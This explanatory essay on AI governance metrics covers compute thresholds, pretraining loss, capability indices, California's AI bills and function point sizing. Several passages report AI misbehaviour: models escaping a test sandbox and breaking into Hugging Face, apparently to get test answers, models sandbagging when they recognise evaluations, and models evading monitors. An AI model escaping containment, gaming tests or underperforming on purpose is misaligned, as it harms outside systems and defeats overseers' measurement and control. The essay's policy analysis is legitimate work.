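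Such curves have accurately predicted the average error, or loss, of the next, larger model that a team builds in the same way. They don't predict what that model will be able to do, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little text consists of, say, working attacks on software. A model could learn to write such attacks with almost no change in its loss.

Total compute doesn't determine a model's loss either. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored about 67% on a broad multiple-choice exam, against 60% for Gopher. The desk's LLM has the opposite imbalance to Gopher, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The same research suggests a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which for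 the same 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives 77 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. A compute threshold would treat these two models as equal, although the larger one would predict text slightly better and need almost ten times as much computation for each answer. That extra computation is why developers often prefer the smaller model.

Scaling laws also contain no term for harm, so they can't show that a more capable model will cause more of it. That claim depends on an argument about how people will use models.

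### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, and that training compute doesn't account for what happens once a model is in use.

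Monotonic here means that more compute always goes with more risk. There are exceptions. For example, further training a model to refuse to help with weapons adds to its total compute but, if the training works, lowers the risk. Such training is a small part of the total, so a first filter can tolerate these exceptions. Instability is a worse problem for a law, because a threshold in a statute stays fixed while the relationship between compute and risk changes.

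California Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his warning that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of thresholds. They agree that better methods will weaken the link between compute and risk, but they expect this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust. Neither side thinks compute measures danger, but they disagree about whether, and how soon, a compute-based filter will miss the models that need scrutiny. There is now a fair amount of evidence on this.

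### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations by improving data, network designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues measured this effect in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law that included the publication date and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

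If the trend continued, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved 4.75 times in the 38 months from President Biden's order of October 2023 to December 2026, a 27-fold reduction. A model as good at predicting text as a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model of 2023 would now need only about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well below even the EU threshold. The range is wide, from 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the slow end to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> at the fast end, which is less than the enquiry desk's LLM. These figures are extrapolated from older data, but even at the slow end, the compute needed falls from the US threshold almost to the EU one.

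Heim and Koessler are right that the change is gradual, but a 27-fold change in three years is fast compared with legislation. They also point out that regulators may have reasons to raise a threshold rather than lower it. Regulators should raise it if they learn that the models above it are mostly harmless, and they might also raise it because cheaper chips and better methods bring more small developers into scope. Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models has to rise as leading developers use more compute, while one meant to catch models capable of a particular harm has to fall as methods improve.

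### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Much of the recent progress comes from what developers do after pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear example in January 2025. It took a pre-trained model and applied reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. According to figures DeepSeek published later, this stage used about 4% as many chip-hours as the original training, so it added little to the model's total training compute.

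DeepSeek then passed the ability on to smaller models by distillation, training them to imitate 800,000 worked examples, most of which its large model had produced. One with 7 billion parameters, slightly smaller than the desk's LLM, scored 55.5% on the same competition. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from the year before, scored 9.3% in DeepSeek's comparison. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, training the 7-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take only 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about one thirty-thousandth of the EU threshold.

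DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a model with 32 billion parameters. That model reached 47%, while a distilled one of the same size reached 72.6%, so the small models depended on a large one to learn from. This partly restores the case for using compute, since a threshold could cover the large model that first acquires an ability, even if it misses the small models that copy it. Regulators would then have a period of warning, which may be short. The example is limited, though, because competition mathematics is a narrow skill with answers that a program can check, and a distilled model may do much worse on subjects that its examples didn't cover.

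### Compute spent on answers

A finished model can also do better by using more compute on each answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt each. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when it used a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts. The model's parameters and training compute were the same each time.

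Repeated attempts help most when someone can easily tell whether one has succeeded. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This helps an intruder breaking into a computer, who can see whether each attack worked, more than it helps someone advising a claimant about housing costs, who doesn't know which of 100 different replies is right. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, so the formula gives the best case.

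Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. He gives no measurements, and a hundredfold saving is probably too high for most tasks. But he is right that the threshold laws leave a gap, because they attach no duties to inference compute. A company can therefore run a modest model on a very large scale without triggering any new obligation.

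Closing the gap would be harder than adding another threshold, because a training run is one long job for one identifiable customer, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by other programs. Monitoring those requests also raises privacy problems. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not too skilled. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware also escapes the cloud companies' controls. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm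 that changes its strategy as it spreads.

### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. Anthropic added that many of them used "considerably less". The company made the disclosure alongside new measurements of how well its models predict text.

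In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed the low figures include everything after pre-training. If so, they are not low because they omit reinforcement learning.

McCandlish didn't name the models or give exact figures, and "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commentator Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, and guesses at about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for one of them. The disclosure is also one company's account of its own training. Still, it is the most direct evidence on the question, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to understate the figure while it is arguing for a lower threshold.

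A Claude model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is not a "frontier model" under California's law, so Anthropic can release it without a transparency report. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of a larger model, and it may publish the same information voluntarily. But Heim and Koessler's filter is meant to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and at 10<sup>26</sup> it misses some of the best models.

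backslashN thinks the disclosure is also bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Some arithmetic supports this. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about four months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Only 2,500 chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the same time, and a cluster of that size is much easier to overlook.

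### The California review

McCandlish also cited a California review that, by his account, said relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold had left incidents outside the law's scope. He probably meant the state Government Operations Agency's November 2026 report. He may instead have meant a separate review of the law, described in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, for which the department took public comments until 1 June.

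The November report followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Standards for all companies would make a compute threshold matter less, because a developer could no longer avoid the basic duties by staying below it.

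The best-documented case suggests that the threshold is not what kept the incidents out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, took part in the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

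The word "threshold" is misleading here because he may not have meant compute. KQED gives two other reasons for the exclusion. The law covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. LawAI, a research institute, considers the legal position far from clear. It notes that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, and that the laws of New York and Illinois define them identically. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, and Mission Local describes it as limited to behaviour outside an evaluation.

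OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the models involved, so the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold may also have excluded them. But if the other readings are right, a lower threshold would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable. McCandlish's point would then hold for incidents that meet the definition of harm and involve a model below the threshold. The public record contains no clear example of such an incident.

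AB 1, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would change both parts of the law. The definition of catastrophic risk would start at one death or serious injury instead of 50, and companies would have to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face attack, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*. For the Hugging Face attack, the wider definition of an incident seems more important than the lower threshold.

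### 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>?

Anthropic wants federal legislation that would apply to large developers with models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP associated with leading models, so it would cover developers of much less capable systems. He argues that compliance costs would burden those smaller companies more and give the large laboratories an advantage.

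McCandlish's figures weaken the first part of the argument. If frontier Claude models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold, not 100 times. Some leading models may have used 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but a model can reach the frontier with less. A threshold set just below the largest known training runs would miss other models of similar ability.

Sacks's point about start-ups is stronger, at least if the law has no test besides compute. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. This also undermines Heim and Koessler's argument that a compute threshold spares small developers, as they partly anticipated. The threshold spares them only while large runs are expensive, and the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls every year.

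A simple remedy is for lawmakers to measure the company as well as the model. In 2025 California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 alongside the compute threshold, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The final law set the test at $500 million. Anthropic's proposal is also limited to large developers. With such a test, Sacks's objection is mostly about how large a developer must be for the rules to apply. But a size test also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

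The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that lawmakers can define the frontier too broadly or too narrowly. On present evidence, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> seems too narrow. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would probably cover most of today's frontier models, but also many other models. How much that matters depends on the duties the law imposes. Having to notify a regulator unnecessarily is a small burden, but having to delay or restrict research unnecessarily could be a large one.

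### SB 27

California's other bill of 7 December, SB 27, would impose restrictions of that kind. The bill, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow the automation of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe its main provisions in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill despite their criticisms, and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

The bill would apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the last 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run would fall far short of this definition.

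Two restrictions would begin on 1 April 2027. First, the company could use no more than a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. Second, the company could not use a frontier model to automate that research for a certain period after the last change to the model's parameters. During this period, it could still sell access to the model, evaluate it and use it for security work. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the period blank.

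The bill uses the 10<sup>25</sup> figure both to help select companies and to set which models the restrictions cover, so a model below it is exempt. Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption one of the bill's two main weaknesses, because a company could do its research with smaller models. They think a newly trained model below 10<sup>25</sup> can probably already beat the older, larger models that would remain available during a delay of several months. The eight-month halving time makes this plausible, since it implies that a new model trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP matches one trained with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year earlier, before counting any gains from distillation or reinforcement learning. A company facing a billion-dollar restriction also has a much stronger reason to design its models to stay below the threshold than one facing a reporting duty. Lifland and colleagues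 recommend removing or revising the exemption.

A cap on the share of compute also creates a new measurement problem, because the bill measures compute in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Modern chips can perform more operations per second with less precise numbers. A company with 200 identical chips might use half for research and half for serving customers. If it counts every chip equally, research has a 50% share. If it counts operations, and the chips serving customers run twice as fast because they use less precise numbers, the research share falls to 33%, even though the research hasn't changed. Lifland and colleagues warn that developers with a wider mix of chips would have more room for such choices. The bill would not require independent checks of the reported allocations until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

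Their other main concern is that the restrictions may come too late and be too weak to matter. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who endorses both bills, is more hopeful and thinks SB 27 could seriously slow progress. Neither can know, because the effect will depend largely on the percentage and the delay.

### Software with no training run

These disputes are all about models trained with large amounts of compute. Most rules-based software uses no training compute because nobody trains it, so the measure can't be used to distinguish a harmless program from a ruinous one. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. Its central rule was simple enough to apply with a calculator. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits.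 This made people with irregular work appear to have been overpaid. On this basis, the government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

Heim and Koessler propose compute thresholds only for general-purpose models and leave other software to other rules, so this case is not an objection to their proposal. But a benefits office needs to assess all its systems, and a training compute of zero does not indicate how much harm a system can cause.

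Training compute distinguishes the LLM from the table at the enquiry desk, but it is a poor guide to how the LLM's risk changes afterwards. If the office adds a free-text box, the risk rises at once while training compute stays the same. If the supplier switches to a newer model trained with half the compute, training compute falls even though the model can do more.

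## Are pretraining loss or capability scores better measures?

A regulator could avoid this last problem by measuring how well a model performs instead of how much arithmetic went into it. One measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well the model predicts text after its first stage of training. Another is a capability score, which combines the fully trained model's results on a large set of tests. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether limits on AI development should rely on loss.

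### From probabilities to perplexity

To measure loss, a tester runs the model on a text it did not see in training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token and averages these values over the whole text.

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/4, its loss is −log<sub>2</sub>(1/4) = 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so here it is 4, which matches the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives half the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 also has a loss of 2 bits per token, because the individual losses of 1 bit and 3 bits average to 2.

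OpenAI uses natural logarithms instead, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Measured this way, the model's loss is 1.39, and its perplexity is still 4.

Loss has a clear advantage over training compute because it falls when a developer improves its methods, as well as when it uses more compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, a compute threshold treats the new model as half the size of the old one, while a limit on loss treats them as equal. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for treating them as equal, since it found that models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size and the amount of text they had learned from. But all these models shared the same training text, type of network and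 way of splitting text into tokens.

### Comparing two laboratories

Models from different companies share none of these things, which makes their losses hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word test passage equally well, each needing 2,600 bits in total. One model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 2 bits per token. The other splits it into 1,600 tokens and has a loss of about 1.6, so it looks better although it isn't. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total number of bits by the number of characters or bytes in the passage, which is the same for every model.

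The test text also has to be the same, because some texts are easier to predict than others. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. Anthropic uses different data and different units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A shared test text would have to stay secret, since a model that had trained on it would score far too well.

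Even one company's figures can have this problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text after GPT-4 and may not have corrected the older figures. OpenAI also admits that its test text is small.

### OpenAI's curve and proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI progress comes mostly from training better predictors of text, and that developers should therefore compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026.

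Pretraining loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). So the probability that the models typically gave the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further major abilities to emerge at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be.

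Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He doesn't give a value for the limit or say who would enforce it.

The matter is urgent if the recent trend continues. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 published models for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would need almost three years to lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the older rate, but less than five months at the newer one.

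gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the trend arose because OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the fall is a one-off, and the rate should drop again.

One of the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges in his measure is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is the *E* in the scaling law. If *E* is 0.60 for OpenAI's test text, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 closes more than a third of the remaining gap to *E*. If *E* is 0.30, it closes only about an eighth. A regulator who sets a limit at 0.70 therefore can't tell how large an improvement the limit blocks.

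### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models, and the latest of these, from November, has a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than Anthropic's best public model, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

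The most serious problem with pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite test score from the research organisation Epoch AI. The table adds the public scores and margins of error from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The exact losses come from a Chinese column, 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

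| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Kaplan's point doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests, since Epoch AI's scores rank the models in the same order and the error margins for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap.

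*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as able. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

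Kaplan would keep loss but also measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures would fit a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period after a company trains a new model.

The two proposals differ less than they appear to, because Pachocki's limits also allow for "other measurements" and he lists the neglect of later training among his proposal's weaknesses. Kaplan's criticism is decisive only against a limit that uses loss alone.

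Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this limit useful but worse than alternatives such as a delay before deployment. They think later training alone may already be enough to turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit, or somebody stole the methods, the next models could quickly make up most of the lost progress.

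### How a composite score works

A single test is too narrow and soon becomes too easy, so Epoch AI combines many. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark, or standard test, a difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

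The slope *a* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the answers right. With a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should get 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 120 and 27% on one of difficulty 140.

Nobody knows *C*, *D* or *a* in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results at once. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's use of the method, explains that no model has to take every test. Models that took both an old and a new test connect the two, so an assessor can compare a model from 2022 with one from 2025 even if they have no test in common.

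The results fix only the distances between models, so Epoch AI has to choose the scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero has no meaning on this scale, and a ten-point gain may matter more in some parts of the scale than in others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a similar problem with METR's measure of how long a software task, timed by how long a human needs, an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply the length by ten.

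### A score as a legal trigger

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission consider benchmark results when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, but the Act sets no score above which duties apply. A legislature that wanted to set such a score would have to settle several questions that researchers can leave open.

A legal threshold based on capability scores would need a rule for uncertainty. Suppose a law had set the threshold at 150 on Epoch AI's scale in December 2025. GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.93, so the first would have been covered and the second exempt. But both scores had margins of error of several points. Only Gemini 3 Pro's entire margin was above 150, and seven models had margins that included 150. Small models have wider margins because most of these models are older or less thoroughly tested. Llama 3.1-8B, which has as many parameters as the enquiry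 desk's LLM, scored 115, with a margin from 94 to 121.

The law would also have to specify how testers run the model. A model usually does better with more inference compute, so Epoch AI lists o3 at its "high" setting and Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. Without a fixed setting, a developer could get below the threshold by running its model with less inference compute.

Someone must then decide when to add new benchmarks. Each addition changes the calculation, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't. A scale used in law would need numbered versions, each with an effective date, much as governments revise the basket of goods behind a price index.

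Finally, the regulator needs its own results. Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes. Keeping the questions private stops other companies from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the score. An independent body would have to write secret tests and run them on unreleased models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, so even California probably can't do this yet.

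### Saturation

Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

The formula shows why a saturated test is nearly useless to a regulator. With a slope of 0.1, a model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2%, and one 50 points above it 99.3%. That 10-point gap is half the distance between Epoch AI's two reference models, yet it changes the score by only about one question in a hundred, a difference that a few errors in the answer key could hide. A composite score stays useful longer because its maintainers can add harder benchmarks, but they have to keep finding them. METR's researchers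 already struggle with this. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities they track have become harder to measure.

Loss doesn't saturate like this, because it can keep falling until a model reaches the floor, whose value is unknown. But it can stay flat while models improve. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before, a change that came around when reasoning models appeared. Over the same period, the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier.

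In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching change, as the Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that this affects test results much more than it affects loss. Even if this hypothesis is wrong, a regulator who had relied on either measure alone would have missed one of the two accelerations.

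### Deliberate underperformance

Developers currently want high test scores because they attract customers. A legal threshold based on those scores would give developers a reason to want low ones, so their present behaviour is a poor guide to how reliable the scores would be under such a law.

A developer can easily inflate a model's loss on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice this at once, but a developer could use a subtler method. Training a model to give one correct token in a hundred a probability 10,000 times too low would raise the average loss by 0.01 × ln 10,000, or about 0.09. A model at 0.68 on OpenAI's scale would then appear to be at 0.77.

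Larsen and colleagues want auditors to catch this by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model themselves to see whether hidden ability comes back. Some cases would remain unclear. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even if this worsened its ordinary loss. Davidmanheim still considers loss harder to manipulate than most alternatives, provided nobody deliberately worsens it on a known test text.

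A model could also lower its own capability scores by recognising a test and answering badly on purpose, without any instruction from its developer. Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising when they are being tested. Deliberate underperformance seems less likely with pretraining loss, since a tester reads the probabilities directly and the model has not yet had the later training that teaches it to pursue tasks.

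### When the numbers arrive

Neither measure is available as early as training compute. A developer can forecast the loss from smaller models and check it throughout pre-training, so the developer could stop training when the loss reached a limit. But the forecast could be wrong, and a developer that learns only halfway through training that a law applies has already spent much of its budget.

A full capability score is available even later, after reinforcement learning and other adjustments. By then the developer can already use the model internally, and a thief can steal it. Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. A rule that applied only to models above a certain score would not have required precautions for the test that produced the score.

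### The six tests, and the enquiry desk

| Test | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Available before harm | Mostly: during pre-training | Partly: before release, but after training |
| Repeatable | Yes, with a shared text and a correction for tokens | Only with fixed tests and settings |
| Compares unlike systems | No | Only systems that can take the tests |
| Tracks potential harm | Weakly | Somewhat better |
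| Resists manipulation | Only with auditors | Only with auditors |
| Registers how a system produces its outputs | In part | No |

Capability scores measure potential harm better than pretraining loss does because they include the effects of reinforcement learning. But an average over many benchmarks can hide a change in the one ability that matters, since a model that improves at chemistry and gets worse at translation may keep the same score. To assess a particular danger, such as hacking or evading monitors, a regulator needs a test of that ability, as Kaplan's list implies.

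Rules-based systems fit neither measure. The benefits office's table gives no probabilities, so it has no pretraining loss. An assessor could treat the table as giving its stored answers a probability of 1 and everything else 0. Its loss would then be zero on the 500 answers and infinite on any other text. The LLM's loss on the same answers would be slightly above zero, because it can choose every correct token while giving each a probability slightly below 1. The table would therefore score better than the LLM on those answers, but an auditor couldn't use that result to assess risk.

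An assessor could not run the tests behind a capability score on the table either, because it accepts only the 500 questions on its menu. If it were given zero on every benchmark, the formula would not produce a finite score. The assessor could not test the LLM through the menu either and would need direct access to the model. The result would describe what the model can do without the menu. This would be useful to know before adding a free-text box, but it would not rank the office's software by risk, since the rule behind Robodebt would also have failed every benchmark.

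An assessor could test both versions on the desk's own job by asking the 500 questions and marking the replies. The table and the LLM would get the same mark.

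## What do function points, counted at the system's boundary, show about an AI system?

For some purposes, the table and the LLM should get the same score. A benefits office that buys an enquiry desk cares about its functional size, meaning how much it does for claimants. Software engineers have measured functional size since the 1970s, mainly to estimate what software should cost.

### Albrecht's problem

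In the mid-1970s, IBM asked Allan Albrecht to measure the productivity of its software projects in a part of the company that was starting to use several programming languages. Counting lines of code, the obvious measure of output, would have made teams that used wordy languages look more productive, because the same program takes more lines in those languages. Albrecht instead measured what users required of the software. He published the method in 1979, and it became known as function point analysis.

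An introduction by COSMIC (2019) compares estimating software work from function points to tiling a bathroom. A tiler who knows the area of the walls and how much one person can tile in an hour can estimate the hours. Similarly, a software team that usually takes eight hours per function point will need about 800 hours for a system of 100 function points. Because the size comes from the requirements, an estimator can calculate it before anybody writes code. Customers also use the size to compare suppliers' prices and to notice when a project is growing beyond its plan. GAO's *Estimating Software Size*, guidance from the US Congress's audit office, includes function point analysis and COSMIC among the methods for sizing software.

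### A COSMIC count, step by step

COSMIC began in 1998 as an informal group of measurement experts dissatisfied with existing methods. Its method became an international standard in 2003.

The measurer first agrees with the client on the purpose of the count, which determines the scope (the software to include) and the functional users (the people, devices and other programs that exchange data with that software). For example, a measurer comparing an office copier with a competitor's counts only the software functions that a person standing at the machine can use. A measurer estimating the programming work treats the buttons, the paper feed and any connected computer as functional users, and counts everything the software must do for them. The two counts will differ for the same copier, so a size means little without its purpose and scope.

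The measurer then lists the events that the software must respond to, such as a new employee joining a company. The response to each event is a functional process. Within each process, the measurer looks for four kinds of data movement:

- An Entry brings data in from a functional user.
- An Exit sends data out to a functional user.
- A Read retrieves data from storage.
- A Write puts data into storage.

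Each movement counts as one COSMIC function point (CFP). It carries one group of data about one thing, such as an employee, and the number of facts in the group makes no difference. COSMIC's introduction works through the process of adding an employee to a simple personnel system:

| Movement | Data |
|---|---|
| Entry | The employee's basic details |
| Entry | Starting salary and date |
| Read | Existing records, to check that nobody has the same ID |
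| Write | The new employee record |
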